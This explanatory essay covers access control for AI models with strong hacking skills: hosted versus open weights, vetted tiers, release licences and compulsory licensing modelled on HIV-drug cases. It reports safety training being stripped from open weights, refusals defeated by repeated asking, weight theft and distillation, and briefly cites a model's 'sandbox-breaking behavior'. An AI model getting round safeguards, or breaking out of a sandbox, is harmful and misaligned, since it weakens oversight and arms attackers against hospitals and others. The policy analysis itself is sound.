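# Licensing, compulsory access and staged release of dangerous AI capabilities

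## What is being controlled, and four ways of controlling it

A dangerous AI capability is something an AI system can do that would let a user cause serious harm. Access control is the set of decisions about who may use such a capability, on what terms, and how soon. These decisions are hard because the same capability is very often what makes the system worth having for defence or research.

Computer security is the clearest example. Suppose a developer runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it. A customer gives the model a piece of software, and the model finds previously unknown flaws and writes exploits for them. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to cause a crash, steal data or take control of the machine. A hospital wants this model because it must find and patch the flaws in its records systems. A gang that extorts money from hospitals wants it too, and could send it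 an identically worded request.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of one such model at Anthropic, an American AI developer. The testers put the model in an isolated container with a program and its source code and asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might lie and ran the program to test the guess. It then either reported no vulnerability or wrote a bug report with a proof-of-concept exploit and reproduction steps. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in a few weeks, including some in every major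 operating system and web browser.

Outsiders could check little of that count at the time, because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic held back the details of the rest. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, the UK government's AI Security Institute confirmed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. It was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Anthropic thought the danger was real enough to restrict the model's launch to selected defenders. In November 2026, OpenAI followed with a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws, which it announced in *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

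A developer cannot easily keep the defensive skills a hospital wants while removing the offensive skills a gang wants. A proof-of-concept exploit lets a maintainer confirm that a reported bug is real, but it also gives an attacker a starting point. Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to write exploits, according to Carlini and colleagues. The skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. The model can also write exploits for flaws that are public but not yet widely patched, so a hospital remains exposed until it installs the fix.

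### What "access" can mean

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that hold what it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. When a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model has open weights, and others can reuse, modify or adapt it, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains. People often call such models open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "open-weight" instead, because developers usually keep back the training code and data. The difference hardly matters to the gang, which needs the weights to run the model but not the training data.

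Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's computers and users send requests to the model. Some users do this through an application such as a chatbot. Others use an API, which lets their own software send the requests. Some APIs also allow fine-tuning, a partial retraining of the model for the customer's needs. Either way, the developer can check and log requests and cut a customer off. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman contrasts this with downloadable models, whose misuse is difficult to track. A developer that publishes its weights also gives up the chance to set rules for users or charge them later, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out.

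Hosting a model allows safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop it from giving some users some kinds of help. Anthropic uses them to sell the same underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. If a Fable user asks for an exploit, a classifier (a program that sorts requests by risk) blocks the request and an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

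Such filters also catch harmless work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges this for the first Fable, though its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. What the filters block also changes between versions. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with the version before it.

The hospital's staff could use the public version to review code, patch known issues and sort security alerts. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for the company's vetted users, lists these among the tasks that need no special approval. Staff may be blocked when they try to prove that a flaw is exploitable, or to run a penetration test, which is an authorised attack on their own systems. For that they need trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users a model with fewer refusals than the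 public version.

"Fewer refusals" can mean that a developer has removed the filters around a model or supplied a model trained to refuse less, and the two differ greatly in OpenAI's tests. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's models complete requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits or bypassing authentication. GPT‑5.6 Sol, the general model, completes 1.5% of them. Vetted defenders in the Daybreak Blue tier get the same model without the outer filters, but it completes only 2.0% because the model itself still refuses many such requests. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers in the Daybreak Red tier, completes 95.0%. The test is OpenAI's own and covers the most offensive kind of request, so it does not measure what Daybreak Blue adds to everyday defence such as malware analysis. Still, a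 hospital told it has "trusted access" should ask whether the developer has removed a filter or supplied a different model.

A customer can also benefit from a capability without directing it. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code and tracks fixes, even if they are outside the verification programme. That may be enough for a hospital that only wants a list of the vulnerabilities in its code.

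Holding the weights gives a user far more than hosted access does. The developer's filters run on the developer's computers and are not part of the file, and a holder can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger and colleagues call the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, and they are right that many release options lie between the extremes. But a developer cannot take back weights it has published, while it can tighten or withdraw hosted access at any time.

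### Non-rival and excludable goods

Economists sort goods by two properties relevant here. A good is non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less for others, which is true of a bread recipe but not of a loaf. A good is excludable if its holder can stop others from using it, which is true of a cinema, because it can require tickets, but not of a street lamp.

Model weights are like the recipe, because a thousand hospitals could use the same file without depleting it. The computing that runs the model is rival, since a chip busy with one hospital's request cannot serve another's. Large models need a lot of computing, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that personal and standard consumer hardware is unlikely to support them, so someone who downloads a model may not be able to run it. But anyone with money can rent machines, and an extortion gang may well be able to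 afford them.

Whether a model is excludable depends on where its weights are. While they are only on the developer's computers, someone can decide who uses the model, but that control is lost once the weights are public.

A developer therefore cannot refuse the hospital access on the ground that the model is in short supply. The developer may, however, have too little computing power or too few staff to vet applicants, or may reasonably fear that thieves will take over the hospital's account. Each of these reasons needs its own evidence.

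Being early, however, is rival. A flaw loses its value to the gang once the hospital patches it, and a patch is of little use to the hospital after the attack. The head start at stake is the time between vetted defenders' first access and the day attackers can get an equivalent capability.

### Four instruments

| Instrument | The question it answers | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Who may profit? | The owner, through a legal right or secrecy |
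| Release licence | May this be offered, and to whom? | A public authority |
| Compulsory access | Who must be served? | A legislature, regulator or court |
| Staged release | In what order? | The developer, sometimes with a government |

Exclusivity is a right, held for private gain, to keep others from making, using or selling something. A patent on a medicine is one example. Exclusivity doesn't require the owner to screen buyers for harm, so an owner under no other constraint could sell to a gang as readily as to a hospital. A safety restriction, by contrast, means refusing some paying customers.

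From outside, the two can look alike, because in both cases a company refuses to supply. Price is one clue. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and $40 per million output tokens for both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so vetted users pay no premium per token for the less restricted version. But price is not conclusive, because a company can gain from gatekeeping in other ways. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that early access for the US government can give a developer an advantage in procurement and protection from competitors.

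A release licence is a public authority's permission to release a model or offer it to certain users. It differs from a duty to assess risk, which leaves the release decision to the company. California's law on frontier models, as CMS reads it, imposes this lighter kind of duty, requiring developers to assess and mitigate catastrophic risks but leaving the decision to release broadly up to them. A release licence also doesn't require the developer to sell. An authority could clear the flaw-finding model for every hospital in the country, and the developer could still refuse to supply any of them.

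Closing that gap requires compulsory access, meaning any legal duty on a developer to let others use a model, whether through hosting, weights or know-how. Organisations have reason to want such a duty, having spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), while the company chose among them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the 150 organisations added in June included healthcare enterprises. Hospitals are therefore not excluded as a class, though a particular hospital may be, and RUSI asks what recourse there is for those "on the wrong side of the line".

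A duty to give access must also specify who gets it. Governments want to inspect models, independent evaluators want to test them, and defenders want to use them. The EU's AI Office can already require access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, but that power does not directly help a defender such as a hospital.

Staged release means giving a capability to a small group first and widening access as the developer or the users meet set conditions. It determines only the order and pace of access. Each stage gives experts a chance to examine how people use the model and add protections before the next group arrives, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) explains. So far, staged release has mostly been the developer's own choice. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators control the tiers instead, which would make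 staged release similar to a release licence.

All four controls can apply to one model at once. A developer might own the flaw-finding model outright, hold a government's permission to offer it to the health sector, be required to give access to any hospital that passes vetting, and start with fifty of them. If one of these conditions were removed, the other three would still apply, so an objection to a company's profits doesn't count against vetting its customers.

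### Two senses of "licence"

The word "licence" is confusing here because it refers to two different acts. A private licence is a contract in which the owner of a technology permits its use on stated terms. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the word this way when it describes developers sharing weights, code and data "under various licences or access controls". Anthropic's terms for vetted security users work the same way, whatever they are called. The hospital has a customer's rights, even if the company's motive is public safety. It accepts conditions, and the company may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

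A release licence is permission from the state, like a licence to drive or to run a pharmacy. The American government did something similar in June 2026, when it approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

A contract and a permit differ in who can refuse permission. The hospital needs a contract when the owner can refuse, and someone needs a permit when the state can. Often both are necessary. A contract attached to published weights can forbid extortion, but a gang that already extorts hospitals will ignore it, and by then the owner can't cut off access. A permit binds a developer that the state can find and punish, but is little use against an anonymous one abroad.

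A "compulsory licence" is a government's authorisation to use a patented invention without the owner's consent, in return for payment. The term draws on both senses of "licence", because the state grants a permission that the private owner has refused. Granting one involves no finding that the invention is safe, so a compulsory licence cannot replace a release licence.

### The order of the decisions

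The first question is whether anyone can limit access, and for how long, because the answer can make the later questions pointless. If a gang can already download an equivalent model, withholding the hosted one takes a defence away from a hospital without stopping the gang. Where access can be limited, the next step is to choose the kind of right or permission that fits the purpose. The long experience with patents and compulsory licences in medicine helps to separate tools aimed at profit from tools aimed at danger. The step after that is to set the stages of release and the tests that users must pass to enter each one.

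A developer can make all of those decisions alone. Governments have to decide whether it should be free to do so, which involves asking first whether a release should need official approval, and then whether a developer that has refused a hospital access should have to provide it. The last task is to find out whether the restriction worked, by measuring how many vulnerabilities defenders fixed during the head start, how long attackers actually had to wait, and how much the delay harmed people who were denied access.

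## Finding out whether access can be limited, and for how long

A developer can keep the flaw-finding capability from the gang only while the gang has no other way to get a model as good. The gang could get one if the developer publishes the weights, a thief copies them, someone trains an imitation on the model's answers, or a rival builds and releases a similar model. Because models are so easy to copy, a developer can rarely restore limits on access once they fail.

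### Copying the file and running the model

A model's size on disk depends on its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At one byte each, one trillion parameters take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 1 Gbit/s line carries a billion bits a second, so it copies the file in 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes. Some open-weight models are larger. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Amazon's Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, copying it would take about 2 hours and 27 minutes. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives about 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which would take a little over six hours. Afterwards, the developer still has its own copy and can serve the hospital exactly as before.

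Running the model takes much more than a fast internet connection. To answer at a useful speed, a machine has to hold the whole file in the memory of its graphics chips. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so a 1-terabyte model needs eight of them, or one standard server, with a little memory left for the work in progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least twenty, or three servers. Storing each parameter in half a byte halves these numbers but lowers quality somewhat. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for any one token. This reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

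This computing can't be used for two jobs at once, and each job has to be paid for separately. In a test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network. The median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A second attack would need about as much computing as the first.

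The cost of running an open model is unlikely to keep a gang out, because companies that host these models sell access cheaply. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a simulated attack of 100 million tokens at roughly $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 on GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 on V4-Pro from DeepSeek, which is also Chinese. The need for a data centre also fades over time. In August 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

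### How control ends

**Publication.** Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer investigate abuse, update the safeguards or retire that copy, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. The developer's safety tests also lose much of their value, because they don't cover the versions that other people make from the original. Any refusals that remain may be easy to get past. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, AISI got around the refusals by asking again a few times.

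A company that publishes a model's weights has to take most of its precautions before release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training before releasing the weights. By the company's own figures, the published model solves 81% of the problems on the xdev-bench-hard benchmark, against 90.5% for a version trained with that data. That is a modest reduction, and someone with the weights could try to train the skill back in.

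After publication, the developer still has its licence terms. Moonshot's terms require a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and take in more than $20 million a year. Very large products must also display the model's name. Terms like these protect Moonshot's income and reputation rather than the public. Publication is a public event with a date, so anyone can tell whether control has ended.

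A thief who copies a model's weights gets a working model without the filters around it. The developer can fix the security flaw, call the police, warn defenders and still control access to its own service, but it cannot control the stolen copy. The damage depends on what the thief does with it. A government that wants the model for its own spies may keep it secret, in which case criminals do not get it. A thief who posts the weights online has in effect published the model. This happened to Meta in 2023, when someone posted the weights of its first LLaMA model on a public forum about a week after the company began giving them to approved researchers.

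Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer has to detect the copying itself. A terabyte leaving the network is conspicuous if somebody is watching for it. The developer can also slow the theft by limiting how fast the machines that hold the weights can send data out. At 10 Mbit/s, a terabyte takes more than nine days to send, though a thief who carries out a disk avoids that limit. If the developer doesn't detect the copying, the first sign of theft may be someone else's model that behaves exactly like the developer's.

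**Distillation** lets a rival imitate a model without breaking in. The rival opens accounts, sends the model a very large number of requests, and trains its own model to give similar answers. The imitation has its own weights and picks up what the answers reveal, but misses much of the rest. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3, Moonshot's earlier model, did far worse at writing exploits than the leading American models. That would make sense if refusals and filters had kept exploits out of the answers a copier could collect. But this is conjecture, and a model with too little training on exploits would show the same weakness.

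If the conjecture is right, a developer should worry most about its vetted accounts, because one dishonest member of a trusted-access programme could give a copier the answers that the public version withholds. The developer can cap requests, close accounts and hide the model's intermediate reasoning. These steps slow the copying and cut off further training data for an existing imitation, but they do not remove what it has already learned. Evidence of copying would appear first in the usage logs, as groups of accounts that send similar questions across a wide range of subjects. Later, a rival's model may repeat the original's odd phrases and mistakes, but this is weak evidence because AI-written text is all over the web and gets into training data by accident.

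Securing a developer's weights does not stop a competitor from independently building an equivalent model. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

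In August Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3, trained to find vulnerabilities by practising in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits. Z.ai chose and ran these comparisons itself. It withheld the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, and then published them.

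After a rival catches up, the original developer can still refuse the gang access, but the capability stays restricted only if the rival refuses too. Benchmark scores and product launches usually show when a rival has caught up, but they don't cover models that a company keeps private. Raschka cautions that laboratories may reach a given score in private before any public model does.

### How long a lead lasts

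Researchers estimate how far closed models lead by taking an open-weight model and finding the date when closed models were at the same level. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026. Its estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, they resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted the open model as matching the closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

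That standard is generous to the open models. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. They add that the true gap may be wider, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, from October 2025, was three months.

General ability is a poor guide to hacking skill, so AISI measured cyber skills directly in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

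AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, including the 32-step corporate attack that Mythos Preview was the first to finish. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these tests, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI therefore estimated an overall lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

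AISI attaches several warnings to this figure. It covers only cyber capabilities, and AISI says it can't be used to draw inferences about other capabilities, so a decision about a biology model needs its own measurement. It does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used fewer of them. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so their real ability is probably a little higher than measured.

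Other cyber estimates from 2026 fall in the same range. The research firm Lyptus put the lag at about 5.7 months in April, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. They used Epoch AI's cyber index, which is built from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test exploit writing. The methods differ too much to show whether the gap grew between July and October.

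The newest figures on general ability are Raschka's, from 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, and Ergo was 175 days behind. A model's gap keeps growing until a better open model appears, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's had already reached 93 days.

A lag in months also doesn't show how far apart two models are on a given task. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in July on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws from the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Four months later, the testing company Vals tested models on two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează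 cu cele americane de top*. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, which required crossing from one company's network into another's. OpenAI's model met 27 of the 31 objectives there, and DeepSeek's met 21. But an attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, against $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model, so an attacker using DeepSeek could afford to fail several times.

Open-weight models are already good enough for some attacks, so keeping a stronger closed model from the gang does not delay them. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

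Meanwhile, the most capable closed models keep improving. In AISI's December test, on a hardened network with no planted way in, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than intended.

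For a cyber capability, six months is a reasonable first guess at the defenders' head start. It can be longer, because most of these lags are measured from a closed model's public release, and vetted defenders may get access earlier. It can be much shorter if someone steals the model or hijacks an account.

### The dispute over delay

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, is among those who think restricting a capability only delays its spread. The lag figures support this view. If the gang will have an equivalent model in about six months anyway, the hospital that fails the developer's vetting is harmed now for the sake of a temporary benefit.

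Supporters of open weights add that people can use a downloaded model without anyone's approval. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

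Supporters of restriction accept that it is temporary and say that the delay is the purpose. AISI calls the gap a "preparation time" for defenders. According to The Next Web, Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. He says a ransomware crew can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital cannot. His point also weakens the case for delay, because a hospital that moves slowly gets less done in six months.

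There is also disagreement about how much harm open weights do in the meantime. After GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with near-frontier cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, so his warning should be treated with some caution. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be smaller than the alarm implies, citing the official tests of Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 is a weaker model, and it was tested before the Firefox exploits.

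In late October, a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" led the AI researcher Nathan Lambert to revisit his position. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also thinks the strain on emergency responders looks like the system working, as more people join the effort to patch. A surge in disclosures is consistent with either view, because disclosures can result from defenders' work as well as from attacks.

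Restricting access may only delay the spread of a dangerous capability, so it shouldn't be treated as permanent protection. A six-month delay may still be worthwhile, and each stronger closed model starts a new lead over open ones. The delay is worthwhile if defenders gain more from it than the people denied access lose by waiting, and that will differ by capability.

### When restriction is not worth attempting

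If the answer is unclear, starting with hosted access is the safer mistake, because the developer can still publish the weights later. Restriction is probably not worth the trouble if any of these is true:

- **The gang can already download a model that does the job.** Test the open model on the actual task, count the cost of each success, and allow for repeated attempts. Overall scores are not enough.
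- **The weights are already in circulation**, whether the developer published them or a thief did.
- **A rival offers the same capability to anyone who pays**, with no vetting and no working safeguards.
- **Ordinary users can get the capability out of the public version anyway.** In that case the developer should repair the safeguards before it starts vetting anyone.
- **The lead will probably run out before defenders can use it.** Count the weeks needed to approve them as well as the weeks they need for the work.

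## What patents and compulsory licences do in medicine, and what carries over

A developer or government that restricts a capability needs a legal means of doing so. Medicine has the longest record with this problem. Governments have had to decide when a company may keep a life-saving product to itself, when to overrule the company, and how to supply a drug that is both useful and dangerous. They use different laws for each decision, some of which suit AI much better than others.

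### The patent bargain

With a patent, an inventor publishes how an invention works, and in return the state lets the inventor stop others from using it for a limited time. TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement that binds every member of the World Trade Organization, sets the international terms. It requires an applicant to describe the invention clearly and completely enough for a person skilled in the field to carry it out. The owner of a patented product may prevent others from making, using, selling or importing it. Protection must last at least 20 years from the day of filing. Drug companies usually file before they test a drug in people, so several of those years pass before the first sale.

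Weber and Mills (2010) point out in *A one-time-only combination* that a new drug is very expensive to develop and fairly cheap to copy. A company that expected rivals to copy its drug at once might never develop it. Patents protect against this copying, but patients pay more as a result. Combination treatments for HIV cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year when they came out in the 1990s. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered generic copies for about $350 a year.

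A patent gives its owner exclusivity, the right to stop others from selling a drug, but not permission to sell it. That permission is a kind of release licence, and it comes from a medicines regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which examines whether the drug is safe and works. A patent office can grant a patent on a drug that later proves poisonous, and a regulator can approve a generic that a patent still keeps off the market.

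### How a compulsory licence works

Article 31 of TRIPS sets the conditions under which a government may let someone use a patent without the owner's consent. The would-be user must normally have first tried to get a licence from the owner on reasonable commercial terms, and not succeeded within a reasonable time. A government may skip this step in a national emergency or other case of extreme urgency, for public non-commercial use such as a free treatment programme, or to correct a practice that a court or agency has found anti-competitive.

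The government must then consider the request on its own merits and limit the licence's scope and duration to its purpose. The licence is non-exclusive, so the owner can keep selling and the government can license other firms too. Even in an emergency, the owner must receive "adequate remuneration", which takes into account the economic value of the licence. The owner can ask a court or another independent body to review the licence and the payment. The government can be made to end the licence once the circumstances that led to it have ended and are unlikely to return.

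A government can grant a compulsory licence without an emergency; an emergency only removes the need to negotiate with the patent holder first. WTO members made this clearer in the 2001 Doha Declaration on TRIPS and public health, after a group of drug companies caused an international outcry by suing South Africa over a law meant to improve access to medicines. *The case for compulsory licensing during COVID-19* (Wong, 2020) explains that the declaration confirms each member's right to decide its own grounds for granting licences. The declaration also lists HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria among the crises that can count as emergencies.

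The declaration did not resolve a problem with Article 31, which requires a licensee to produce mainly for the domestic market. The Government of Canada's *Compulsory Licence* explains that a rich country could license a factory to supply its own people, but not to supply a poor country that had no factories. WTO members waived the rule in 2003. They later made the waiver permanent through an amendment, Article 31bis, which took effect in January 2017, according to the news service Intellectual Property Watch (2017).

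Under this system, the importing country tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much. The exporting country licenses a manufacturer to make that amount, and the manufacturer marks the product to distinguish it from the original. The patent owner is paid once, in the exporting country, at a rate that reflects what the licence is worth to the importing country.

### Brazil and efavirenz

Brazil has guaranteed free HIV treatment by law since 1996. By 2007 its most widely used HIV drug was efavirenz, from the American company Merck. The journalist Luisa Massarani reported at the time that the health ministry expected about 75,000 people to be taking it by the end of that year. Merck charged $1.59 a tablet, or $580 per patient per year. According to *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil*, that was below Merck's $697 price for middle-income countries with similar HIV rates, but above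 the average that other middle-income countries paid.

Brazil and Merck began negotiating the price of the drug efavirenz in November 2006, but the talks failed, according to Rodrigues and Soler (2009) in *Licença compulsória do efavirenz no Brasil em 2007*. Brazil wanted to pay $0.65 a tablet, the price Merck charged Thailand, and generic manufacturers were offering $0.45. On 24 April 2007 the health minister declared efavirenz to be of public interest, which gave Merck seven days to respond. Merck offered $1.11, and Brazil's president signed the compulsory licence on 4 May.

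The first 3.3 million generic tablets arrived 59 days later, at $0.46 each. Two Indian companies, whose versions the World Health Organization (WHO) had already checked for quality, delivered 27 million tablets by March 2008. The annual cost of treatment with the drug fell by 71%. Rodrigues and Soler estimate the saving at $30.6 million, which matches the price difference multiplied by the number of tablets.

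The later savings were smaller than the government had hoped. Massarani reported a forecast of nearly $236.8 million by 2012, but ITPC's *Compulsory vs. voluntary licensing* (2025) gives $104 million for 2007 to 2012 and a price cut of 58%. ITPC campaigns for compulsory licences, so it had no obvious reason to understate their benefits. A 58% cut from $1.59 leaves about $0.67, well above the price of the Indian tablets. Brazil later switched to making the drug itself, and higher local costs may explain part of the shortfall.

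The licence's official text, Câmara dos Deputados' *Decreto Nº 6.108, de 4 de maio de 2007* (2007), limits it to the national AIDS programme and makes reproduction for any other purpose unlawful. The licence ran for five years, and the government later extended it by another five. Merck received 1.5% of the price of the generics, or about 0.7 cents a tablet, which was roughly $186,000 for the 27 million tablets imported. Those tablets would have cost Brazil $42.9 million at Merck's old price.

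Brazil had often won lower prices by threatening to issue a compulsory licence. *Additional inputs for the preparation of documents to the 30th Session* (2019), by the Brazilian patent office INPI, describes how the American company Abbott cut the price of its HIV drug Kaletra in 2005, two weeks into such negotiations. According to Wong, the price eventually fell from $3,241 to $1,380 per patient per year. But Thailand issued a licence for the same drug and imported generics at $676.

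Weber and Mills report that, in response to Thailand's compulsory licences, Abbott refused to launch several newer drugs there and the US government put the country on a trade watch list. They think fear of such reactions explains why fewer than twelve countries had issued compulsory licences for their own markets by the end of 2008.

Brazil later relied more on private licences. In 2020 a government laboratory signed a confidential licence with ViiV Healthcare for the HIV drug dolutegravir. According to ITPC, a critic of such deals, Brazil pays about 20 times the international benchmark price under the licence and still imported all of its supply in 2025. These claims are hard to check because the contract is secret.

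### Canada and Rwanda

Canada passed a law in May 2004 to let its companies use the new export system. That December the generic manufacturer Apotex agreed to make a tablet that combined three HIV drugs. Weber and Mills trace the delays that followed. The tablet was not on the law's list of permitted exports, and the cabinet took until September 2005 to add it. The health ministry approved the tablet in July 2006, but Apotex still had no right to make it for export.

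Apotex needed the patent owners' consent or a compulsory licence for the tablet. *Revisiting the TRIPS regime* (Amollo, 2009) counts nine patented inventions in it. Four firms held the relevant patents, and three would grant a private licence only on further conditions. Apotex could not get a compulsory licence until it named a customer, and no country wanted to be named. Governments told the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières that they feared pressure from drug companies and the World Bank. The Clinton Foundation finally put Apotex in touch with Rwanda, which notified the WTO in July 2007.

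Rwanda asked for 260,000 packs, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Canada first to notify compulsory licence to export generic drug* (2007). Intellectual Property Watch (2007) reported that Canada authorised 15.6 million tablets. Apotex charged only what the ingredients cost, because it had to compete with Indian manufacturers. It shipped the first seven million tablets in September 2008, 14 months after Rwanda's notice and more than four years after the law passed. The second and last shipment followed in September 2009, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2009). By January 2017 no other country had used the export system.

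Campaigners and generic companies blame the procedure, which limited each licence to one drug, one country, a stated maximum quantity and two years. Weber and Mills agree that the procedure did harm, but think the fear of retaliation mattered more. They disclose in their article that Weber worked for a law firm that had Apotex as a client. Still, the dates are public and support the complaint about delay. They don't show how many patients went without treatment because of the delay, since some countries could buy Indian generics without the export system.

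Canada's method of setting the payment was more successful. It ties the royalty to the importing country's rank on the United Nations' Human Development Index, from about 0.02% of the contract's value for the lowest-ranked country to 3.5% for the highest. Campaigners who disliked the rest of the law praised this formula, which avoids disputes over the rate by setting it in advance.

### Permission without know-how

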